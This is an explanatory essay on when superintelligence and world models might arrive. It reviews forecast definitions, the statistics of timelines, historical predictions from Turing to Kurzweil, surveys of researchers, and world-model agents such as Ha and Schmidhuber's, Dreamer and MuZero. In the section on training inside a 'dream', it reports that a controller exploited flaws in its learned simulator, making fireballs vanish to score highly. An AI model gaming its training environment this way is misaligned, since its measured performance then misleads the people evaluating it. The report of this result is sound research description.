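# When artificial superintelligence and world models might arrive: the forecasts and the evidence

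## What superintelligence, a world model and a timeline mean

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans, or large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet. A world model is an internal model of an environment that predicts how the environment changes, including in response to actions. The term has several meanings, and whether AI systems already have a world model depends on which one is used. Researchers, company heads and journalists often say that both will arrive soon. Checking that claim requires knowing what would count as arrival and what a forecaster means by a date like "2030".

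### Two readings of "just beyond the horizon"

The approaching reading is that these capabilities are absent today and will be here soon. The receding reading is that they keep looking equally close for decades. The two can both be true because the first is about machines and the second is about forecasters, who may be right now even if they have been wrong for forty years.

The simplest check is to measure the gap between the day a forecast is made and the date it names. From one forecast to the next, that gap should shrink by a year every year if the forecast is on course, and stay the same or grow if the goal is receding. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) would come in 2010, and in 1999 he revised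 the date to 2040. His gap grew from 22 years to 41. To conclude that the goal is receding, we would need to see that pattern across many forecasters over a long time. We could conclude that it is approaching if forecast dates held still or moved earlier as they got nearer, and if intermediate steps named in advance arrived on schedule.

Forecast dates also move when forecasters correct their models. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed back its median date for the full automation of coding by about three to five years. It attributed most of the change to fixes in its own model and less to new evidence. About three months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his own date earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so the year's changes support neither reading.

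Forecasters can also change the milestone they are predicting. In April 2025 the group forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI as productive as a company project would be if every programmer matched its best one, worked thirty times faster and existed in thirty copies. By December its headline milestone was an "Automated Coder", which has a weaker efficiency requirement. The difference between the two headline dates therefore partly reflects the change of definition.

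### The milestones, from easier to harder

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches humans across most cognitive tasks |
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI |
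| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI far exceeds the best humans, or large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks |

The order is approximate. AGI is at the bottom because matching the median person on any single skill is a low bar. But AGI requires breadth and the Automated Coder does not, so the Automated Coder could well come first. HLMI, the term used in surveys of AI researchers, covers "every task", which on a plain reading includes physical ones, so TED-AI with poor robots would still fall short of HLMI.

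AC and SAR both depend on a choice between two companies, one with people and no AI, the other with AI and no people. This test is easier to pass than it may sound, because a human engineer might still be worth employing at the AC milestone; the company would give up its engineers before its AI only if it had to choose. It is also hard to tell from a benchmark whether an AI has passed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they do not know what length of coding task an AI would have to master to count as an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would be enough.

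The December 2025 post gives a more concrete test for TED-AI. A system qualifies if, placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, since there might not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI-relevant computing power.

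AGI is the most loosely defined of these terms. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies it to a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task a human can, which is a higher bar than "most tasks, at the level of a median person". METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, cites OpenAI's charter, a financial definition reportedly used by Microsoft and OpenAI, and a reported remark by Microsoft's chief executive that true AGI means 10% economic growth. The AI Futures Project has largely dropped the term, using it only as a vague label for all these concepts together.

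Forecasters who agree about everything can still give different dates if they are dating different milestones. Suppose two forecasters both expect an Automated Coder in late 2030 and superintelligence five years after that. These dates are close to the middle results of the AI Futures model in December 2025, with the settings of Eli Lifland, another of its forecasters. If one tells a newspaper 2030, meaning the coder, and the other says 2035, meaning superintelligence, the newspaper could report that experts are split even though their forecasts are the same.

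Forecasters who roughly agree overall can still disagree about particular milestones. A commenter in the discussion of *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) found on reflection that their views were close to Lifland's overall, but they expected the Automated Coder sooner and TED-AI later. Surveys can produce far larger gaps between milestones. One from 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the automation of all human occupations.

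### How high is the bar for superintelligence?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the term, defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Google DeepMind's June 2026 report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), sets a higher bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI), which must outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. Genewein and colleagues chose this definition partly for convenience. An ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and comparing it with collectives avoids having to decide whether the copies are one mind or many.

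They also say the system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, the workforce of an entire research field, who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. It should finish in a tenth of the time or less. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, don't qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain.

Freezing the humans' technology at 2010 levels keeps the definition of ASI from receding as tools improve. Better tools make people more capable, so a bar set at "what humans can do" would otherwise rise along with the machines. In the extreme case, humans could match any ASI by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system an ASI once adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference, but they set this bar aside as potentially much harder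 to reach.

The AI Futures Project measures against individuals instead. It defines ASI as an AI whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional, across virtually all cognitive tasks. "Median professional" means the median result if everyone who sat the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained for the job, so that small or unusually selective professions do not distort the gap. An AI could meet this definition and Bostrom's, but not DeepMind's, if a well-run institute of ten thousand people could still beat it on a ten-year problem. Genewein and colleagues grant that a system at expert level across the board, such as TED-AI, would arguably be a kind of superintelligence between their AGI and their ASI.

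Each of these lines is a choice rather than a natural break. The DeepMind report uses a theoretical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. The score is continuous, so someone has to choose which values count as AGI and ASI. The report's routes from AGI to ASI are discussed later, with the models of that transition.

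### Three things people call a world model

The idea of a world model is older than AI. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and uses it to try out alternatives before acting. Early AI researchers embraced the idea, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. In the late 1960s a program called SHRDLU answered questions about blocks on a table using a hand-built model of them. Hand-built models failed in messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks, which learn their models from data, brought the idea back.

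Today the term covers three different things, and "have they arrived?" has a different answer for each.

An *inner representation* is a world model that forms inside a system trained for some other job. For example, a language model trained to predict text might also build a consistent picture of what the text describes, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. Language models do this partly, but people dispute how far, and the answer depends on how much consistency one requires before calling something a "model". Prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, took it as obvious that language models build such a picture. According to the Quanta article from September 2025, what researchers find looks more like a collection of separate rules of thumb, some of which contradict each other.

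A *planning simulator* is a network that engineers train on purpose to predict what happens next, given the current situation and an action. An agent can use it to test several courses of action, then carry out the one with the best predicted result. This is almost exactly what Craik described. Planning simulators have existed for years for narrow tasks, such as driving a virtual race car, but one that works in an open-ended setting, such as a stranger's kitchen, is still a research goal.

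A *scene generator* produces video or a 3D environment that a user can move through, with each new view depending on what the user does. Google DeepMind's Genie models are the best-known examples. These systems already exist, but it is still unclear how long their scenes can stay consistent and how closely they can follow real physics.

A system that is a world model in one sense may not be one in the others. A generator can draw a convincing street and still be useless for choosing actions, and a planner may never need to draw a picture. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued for a planner with a new architecture that does not generate images or text. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have bet that a world model will form by itself inside a network trained on enough video, simulation and other data. The meaning of a claim that world models are close, or already here, therefore depends on which of the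 three senses the speaker has in mind.

### How to read a timeline

Forecasts with explicit odds exist mainly for the steps from AGI to ASI. Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the date when a defined milestone is reached. A single year in a headline is one number from that distribution, and its meaning depends heavily on which number it is. Here is an invented example of a forecast made at the start of 2027 for some milestone.

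| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 10% | 32% |
| 2030 | 7% | 39% |
| 2031 | 5% | 44% |
| 2032 | 4% | 48% |
| 2033 | 4% | 52% |
| 2034–2043 | 20% (2% a year) | 72% |
| 2044–2063 | 18% (0.9% a year) | 90% |
| Later, or never | 10% | – |

The *mode*, the single most likely year, is 2028. The *median*, the year in which the cumulative chance passes one half, is 2033. The median is later because arrival cannot happen in the past but could be delayed for decades. Although 2028 is the most likely year, the forecast gives a 78% chance that arrival comes later or never. The 80% *interval*, which leaves out a tenth of the probability at each end, runs from 2028 to 2063. The forecast has no average date because it includes some probability that arrival never happens.

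If 2027 and 2028 pass without the milestone or any other news, the forecaster removes those two rows and rescales the rest. The median then jumps from 2033 to 2038, going from about six and a half years away to about nine and a half. The mode moves to 2029, which is now the current year. As long as nothing happens, the forecaster will keep naming the current year as the most likely one and pushing the median back, without changing his or her mind about anything. Slipping dates are therefore weak evidence of a mistake. In a well-judged forecast, the slips are balanced by cases in which the event comes early, but superintelligence can arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can check the balance directly. The next best check is to compare forecasts of intermediate milestones with what happens.

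Real timelines have the same shape. In December 2025 Lifland put a 10% chance on full coding automation arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The 10% date is five years before the median, and the 90% date is more than fifty years after it. The model behind his forecast gave a median of late 2030, and he added time for its unknown flaws and for possible shortages of training data. It therefore helps to check whether a date is a model's output or the forecaster's overall judgement.

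People have confused mode and median when discussing *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others in which AI reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time it came out, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the scenario kept its date because he still considered 2027 the most likely year. In a later discussion, *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of the scenario's authors recalled that most of them had modes around 2027 to 2028.

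A reply there pointed out that a scenario written by repeatedly asking "what is most likely to happen next?" will tend to reach its end too early. Suppose a project has ten stages, each of which most often takes three months but averages six, because some take much longer. Adding up the most likely durations gives two and a half years, but the most likely total is nearer to five, since a few of the ten stages will almost certainly take much longer than three months.

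Genewein and colleagues doubt that a mean or median is much use for decisions in this field. When growth is self-reinforcing, small differences in the assumed rate lead to very large differences in the predicted date. They recommend using several models and revising them often.

Finally, many forecasts are *conditional*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote in November that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". To get an unconditional forecast from this, a reader has to estimate the chance of a slowdown. If, to use invented numbers, arrival in 2027 has a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and a slowdown has a 30% chance, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. A reader could therefore agree with the forecast about the technology and still think arrival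 in 2027 slightly less likely than not. The condition matters here because the same post urges an industry-wide pause. If the companies took that advice and 2027 ended without such a researcher, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because its condition would not have been met.

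## 1950 to 2013: predictions by individuals and the first surveys

Soon after the first electronic computers ran, people began predicting when human-level AI would arrive, so several of the early predictions can now be checked against what happened.

### Turing, Simon and Good

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a billion bits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of telling them apart after five minutes. He also expected that by the end of the century people could speak of machines thinking without being contradicted.

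Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, but he did estimate the storage and labour required. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the lower values and supposed that most of the capacity held visual impressions, so a billion bits should be enough for the imitation game. Speed was no obstacle, because electronic parts already ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people could finish the programming in fifty years if none of their work was discarded. As a quicker method, he suggested programming a machine to resemble a child's mind and then educating it, partly by reward and punishment.

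In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. He and his colleague Allen Newell had written some of the first programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, and he expected the same methods to extend to the rest of human thought.

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, that such a machine would "more probably than not" arrive within the twentieth century, to paraphrase him only slightly. He thought it would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of the networks behind today's AI. But he is remembered mainly for his argument about what would happen next, which he had already sketched in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons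 and other automata*. With its unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. If people managed to design the first ultraintelligent machine, then that machine, being a far better designer, could produce a better one.
4. The better machine would be a better designer still, so the process would repeat.
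5. **Each round would bring enough improvement, soon enough, to keep the process from slowing down.**
6. There would therefore be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Later models are attempts to quantify step 5. The other steps could all be true even if each generation of machines were only slightly better than the last and took twice as long to design, because the easy improvements had already been made. In 1950 Turing had used a comparison that fits machine design, though he applied it to ideas. A stray neutron entering an atomic pile below critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a larger pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Good assumed that machine design would be like the larger pile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, later restated the argument as a question about how fast intelligence grows when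 it is reinvested in producing more intelligence.

The six-step argument does not include a date. Good's guess about the twentieth century was separate, so the fact that he guessed wrong does not make the argument stronger or weaker.

### Vinge, Bostrom and Kurzweil

By the 1990s forecasters had decades of data on computer hardware and relied heavily on it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) expected the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He acknowledged that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years, so he added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed for several routes, including computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain.

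Vinge also described how he might be wrong. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could leave the hardware of the day ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. In that case, he wrote, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s and there might never be a runaway.

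Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, calculated when supercomputers would match the brain's processing power. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses that carry around 100 signals a second, at perhaps 5 bits a signal. That comes to roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Moravec had reached a lower figure, 10¹⁴, by comparing the retina with computer programs that detect edges in images and scaling up to the whole brain. The fastest computer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Assuming that speed doubled every twelve to eighteen months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

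He expected researchers to develop the software by copying the brain's basic learning principles. His "wild guess" was that neuroscience would work these out in fifteen years, by about 2012. He expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, since AI would help to build better AI and faster chips alone would make it think faster. Together, these arguments formed his case for superintelligence in the first third of the century. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and that he gave less than a 50% probability to superintelligence by 2033.

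The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave firmer dates in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he set the Singularity, a profound transformation of human life by machine intelligence, at 2045. He relied on exponential growth in computing power per dollar and on progress in scanning the brain. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala write that in his 1999 work Kurzweil treated biological evolution, technology and computing as one category that followed a single accelerating trend. In their view, the main evidence for that trend was Kurzweil's own expertise.

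| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Interrogators go wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Failed; came true about 25 years late |
| Turing | People speak freely of machines thinking | 2000 | Too vague to score |
| Simon | Machines can do any work a person can | 1985 | Failed |
| Good | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | Did not happen |
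| Vinge | The means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Too vague to score |
| Vinge | Superhuman intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030 | End of 2030 | Not yet due |
| Bostrom | Supercomputers match the brain's estimated speed | 2004–2008 (low estimate), 2015–2024 (high) | Correct |
| Bostrom | Neuroscience supplies the principles for the software | About 2012 | Failed as a route to human-level AI |
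| Bostrom | Superintelligence, at less than 50% | 2033 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil | The Singularity | 2045 | Not yet due, and hard to score |

Turing's first prediction came true later than he expected, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran his game with modern language models. They reported in 2025 that after five minutes, interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a persona. Kurzweil's prediction is still open because he had a harder test in mind. His bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor requires two-hour interviews.

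Vinge's thirty-year prediction is hard to score because he predicted only that the "means" to create superintelligence would exist. Someone who believes today's methods will lead to superintelligence could say the means existed by 2023, and nobody could check this until superintelligence arrived. Good's forecast is hard to score because "more probable than not" might mean 55%, and forecasts made at 55% should fail almost half the time.

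Bostrom was right about the hardware. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure by 2005, and IBM's Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. He was much less accurate about the software. He thought that backpropagation, which trains neural networks by passing errors backwards through them, worked for a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Nearly all of today's large models depend on it.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions

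Famous forecasts may be unrepresentative, since people like to retell the embarrassing ones. Armstrong and Sotala used a broader sample of 257 predictions about AI from the 1950s onwards. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, had collected them through a systematic search of the literature. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a timeline for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each timeline to a single "median" date and compared it with the year the prediction was made.

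They tested two popular claims about AI predictions. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, so that they will live to see it. The data did not support this. The second is that people always predict AI is 15 to 25 years away. The data gave this some support, since dates in that range were the most common among both experts and non-experts. Such a date is appealing because it is soon enough to matter, but few people will remember the prediction by the time it can be checked.

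Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed. The comparison with non-experts was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, published by the research project AI Impacts, reported that the public dataset had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column called "expert authority", which recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction. This category would exclude an expert who gave a model or an argument, but could include a journalist who relied on experts. It included 62 predictions and excluded 33, the same numbers given for experts and non-experts in the original comparison.

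As a result, Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two others were on both sides, depending on whether they had given reasons on that occasion. Grace found only about ten obviously misplaced entries beyond such duplicates, but thought this enough to make the result little use as evidence about experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that there had been an error, and Armstrong supplied a new breakdown by profession:

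| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers and futurists were the most optimistic groups, and people outside all these fields were the least optimistic. The clustering still appeared in a slightly wider window, except among the outsiders. Armstrong warned, however, that the data were extremely sparse.

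The experts' forecasts may still be inaccurate. AGI researchers may be optimistic because they know more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose the field. Experts' predictions also differed by decades, so most of them must be wrong whichever date proves right. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh again judged expert opinion on timelines to be unreliable in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014).

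### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Published predictions come from people who chose to make them. A survey can also reach researchers who would never have volunteered a date. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent a questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies, a response rate of 31%. The replies came from four groups:

- 43 of 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI
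- 72 of 111 participants in two conferences on AGI and its impacts
- 26 of 250 members of the Greek association for AI
- 29 of the 100 most-cited authors in AI

They asked about HLMI, which they defined as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This definition is easier to meet than the one in later surveys. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine.

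The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the middle date as 2040–2050, because the median was 2040 among the AGI conference-goers and 2050 among the most-cited authors. The conference-goers gave 42% of all replies, which pulled the overall median towards theirs. We also can't know how the 71 most-cited authors who didn't reply would have answered.

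Respondents also estimated how likely machines would be, once HLMI existed, to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Most respondents did not expect the rapid explosion that Good had described, but they did expect superintelligence within a generation of human-level AI. The most-cited authors were more doubtful and gave 5% and 50%. The survey gives no date for superintelligence, and adding thirty years to 2040 would not produce one, because the 2040 date is a 50% estimate and the thirty-year interval is a 75% estimate.

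### What past failures imply for forecasts made now

Missed predictions, such as Simon's for 1985 and Good's for 2000, are weak evidence against a prediction of superintelligence by 2030. A list of missed dates, like a forecast whose date keeps moving later, would look the same in the last year before superintelligence as it would if superintelligence were impossible.

Suppose someone had believed from 1950 onwards that human-level AI had a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. They would always have put the median arrival date twenty years away, much like the forecasters in Armstrong and Sotala's collection, and they would not have been contradicting themselves. Yet under that belief, the chance of no arrival by 2012 was only about 12%, so the typical forecaster of the period was probably too optimistic, though not absurdly so. This reasoning does not excuse Simon, who predicted twenty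 years without giving any odds.

In reply to the argument from past failure, Bostrom said that the computers of the 1970s had about the power of an insect's brain, so AI could not have succeeded then, and that this cause of failure would be gone once the hardware caught up. This explains the early failures fairly well but was less successful as a guide to the future. The hardware reached his lower estimate by 2005, yet in 2008 he still saw no major breakthrough in general AI. He had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such machines, and neural networks did improve rapidly in the 2010s, but by a different route from the one he expected.

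Most of these forecasts were weakest in the step from hardware to software. Turing could estimate storage, and Vinge and Bostrom could extrapolate processor speeds, but none of them had a measure of how close the programs of the day were to human ability, so they relied on judgement. Modern forecasts that go from hardware to software in the same way deserve the same suspicion. Intermediate milestones are a useful check only if they concern what AI systems can do. Bostrom's milestones concerned hardware, and getting them right did not help him predict when the software would arrive.

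## 1990 to 2022: world models as a part of an intelligent agent

Trying out actions on an internal model has also been proposed as a way to build an intelligent agent. Between 1990 and 2022, researchers turned this idea into working programs, mostly for games and simulated robots.

### From Craik to Schmidhuber

Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, divided thinking into three processes. A person translates an external event into symbols, reasons from them to other symbols, and translates the result back into an action or an expectation. This lets an engineer judge whether a bridge will bear a train without building it first. Craik noted that some machines already did the same. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations as a tide does. Craik also warned that any model must break down somewhere, because it differs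 from what it imitates.

Control engineers have used predictive models since the 1950s, according to LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). They wrote equations for how a machine responds to its controls, calculated the results of possible settings and applied the setting with the best predicted result. Around 1990, several researchers tried to replace the hand-written equations with a neural network that learns from experience. Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* describes one version.

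His agent had two neural networks. The controller chose actions, and the model predicted the agent's next inputs, including "pain" and "pleasure" signals that indicated how well it was doing. To improve the controller, the algorithm needed to calculate how a small change in an action would change the pain that followed. It couldn't get this derivative from the real environment, but it could compute it from the model by passing the error backwards through the model and into the controller.

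Schmidhuber saw that if the controller settled on one action, the model would never learn what the alternatives did. He suggested an extra reward whenever the model's predictions were wrong, which would push the agent towards things it had not yet learned to predict. His students tested the method on small problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Before training, the pole fell after about 25 time steps on average. After a few hundred trials, it sometimes stayed up for more than 1,000. The best results, however, came from using exact equations supplied by hand instead of a learned model.

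### A small example of planning, and how errors compound

A toy car stands still, 5 metres from a wall. Each second it can speed up by 1 metre per second, hold its speed or brake by the same amount, and it then travels for one second at the new speed. The goal is to get close to the wall without touching it. A plan's cost is the distance left plus the final speed, or 100 if the car touches the wall. Here are the model's predictions for three plans:

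| Plan | Predicted distance covered after 1, 2 and 3 seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up, speed up, speed up | 1 m, 3 m, wall | 100 |
| Speed up, speed up, brake | 1 m, 3 m, 4 m | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Speed up, hold, brake | 1 m, 2 m, 2 m | 3 + 0 = 3 |

There are 27 possible three-step plans, and "speed up, speed up, brake" is the best of them. The car carries out only the first action, checks where it actually is and plans again. There are about 3.5 billion possible 20-step plans, so a planner can't try them all. It has to search selectively or start with one plan and adjust it bit by bit.

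For longer plans, the model has to work from its own predictions. Thrun, Möller and Linden did this in 1990 with a chain of copies of one network, in which each copy took the state predicted by the previous copy as its input. This works if each predicted state is close to the true one. If each step is 5% off, the effect over 20 steps depends on the kind of error:

| Error per step | Chance that all 20 predictions are right, if errors are random mistakes | Error after 20 steps, if each step overestimates by the same percentage |
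|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 22% |
| 5% | 36% | 165% |
| 10% | 12% | 573% |

The middle column applies to mistakes such as failing to predict that a door is locked, and for a 5% error it is 0.95²⁰. The last column applies to quantities such as speed, where each step multiplies an estimate that is already too high, and for a 5% error it is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65. Both are simplifications, because some errors fade and others grow much faster. A marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom even if the model gets its path wrong, but in chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. Planning again after every step helps, because each new observation corrects the starting point. But the agent still has to choose its next action by looking ahead, and the later steps of that prediction may be badly wrong.

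Planning also makes these errors worse. A planner that compares thousands of plans picks the one with the best predicted result, and sometimes that plan looks best only because the model is wrong about it.

### Ha and Schmidhuber: training inside a "dream"

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, ran into this problem with an agent that learned video games from the picture on the screen. It had three parts:

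1. The *encoder* compressed each frame into a short list of numbers, 32 for a racing game and 64 for a shooting game. It learned to keep enough information to redraw the frame roughly.
2. The *recurrent predictor* took those numbers, the agent's action and its own memory of earlier frames, and predicted the numbers for the next frame. It produced a range of possibilities with probabilities, because a monster in the game might or might not fire.
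3. The *controller* chose an action by taking weighted sums of the frame's numbers and the predictor's memory.

Almost all of the agent's complexity was in the encoder and predictor, which together had about 4.8 million adjustable parameters in the racing game, compared with 867 in the controller. These two parts learned from 10,000 rounds of random play without seeing the score. An evolutionary algorithm then tried many versions of the controller and kept varying the ones that scored best.

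The finished agent averaged 906 points over 100 random tracks, where 900 counts as solving the game and the best earlier result was 838. When the controller saw only the current frame's numbers, it averaged 632. A slightly larger controller with the same input averaged 788, so the predictor explains some of the improvement but perhaps not all of it. In this game, too, the agent reacted rather than planned, using the predictor's memory as a hint about what was coming.

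The shooting game was a more direct test of the world model. The agent has to dodge fireballs, and its score is the number of frames it survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber also trained the predictor to forecast whether the agent would die in the next frame, so that it could simulate the whole game. They trained the controller entirely inside this simulation, which they called a "dream", and then moved it to the real game. A setting called temperature controlled how random the dream was.

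| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, and 750 counts as solving it. At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the dream never fired, so a controller could score almost perfectly without learning to dodge. In some early runs, the controller moved in ways that made fireballs disappear as they formed. Raising the temperature added randomness that made such tricks unreliable, so the controller had to learn something that also worked in the real game.

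At a temperature of 1.15 the agent clearly beat the previous best score of 820, though its scores varied widely between games. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature only by trying the controllers in the real game, so training in the dream did not completely replace real experience. Random play was enough to train the model only because the games were simple. In a harder game a random player would never reach most of the situations that matter, so Ha and Schmidhuber proposed alternating between acting in the real environment and improving the model.

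### Dreamer and MuZero

The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed from 2019, work in this alternating way. The agent compresses what it sees into a *latent state*, a list of numbers that describes the situation, and makes its predictions in those terms. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it received.
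2. The world model learns from these records. It predicts the next latent state from the current state and action, compares the prediction with the state it computes once the next image arrives, and also learns to reconstruct the image and predict the reward.
3. Starting from stored situations, the model generates imagined trajectories, typically 15 steps long, without drawing any images. A network called the *actor* chooses the actions.
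4. A second network, the *critic*, learns to estimate the total future reward from each imagined state, and the actor learns to choose actions that lead to higher estimates.

The critic makes such short trajectories useful by estimating the rewards that come after them. The agent adds this estimate to the predicted rewards over the imagined steps, so it doesn't have to chain hundreds of predictions together. The critic can be wrong too, but its errors don't build up step by step in the way the model's prediction errors do. If the actor learns to exploit a flaw in the model, it will try the same actions in the real environment, where they will fail and give the model new data to learn from.

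The first Dreamer controlled simulated robots from camera images. The second version, released in 2020, described each state with categories instead of continuous quantities and reached human-level scores on a standard set of 55 Atari games. DreamerV3, released in January 2023, used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. It was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a hand-made series of lessons, although its version of the game let players break blocks faster than usual. Earlier agents usually needed retuning for each new kind of task, so the fixed settings were arguably a bigger advance than the diamonds. DreamerV3 still had to learn each task separately, with a lot of practice.

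MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns three functions. The first turns recent observations into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the next hidden state and the predicted reward. The third takes a hidden state and predicts a *value*, meaning the expected future result, and a *policy*, meaning how promising each possible action is. MuZero does not reconstruct images, and its hidden state doesn't have to resemble a chessboard or a screen. Training only requires the hidden state to lead to correct predictions of reward, value and policy.

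MuZero chooses a move by building a tree of possible futures. It uses its policy to select which branches to explore, its model to predict where they lead, and its value function to estimate how good each position is without playing to the end. The search usually finds better moves than the policy alone, so MuZero trains its policy to match the results of the search. With this method it matched AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program, at Go, chess and shogi, even though AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game and MuZero had to learn their effects. It also set a new record on Atari games.

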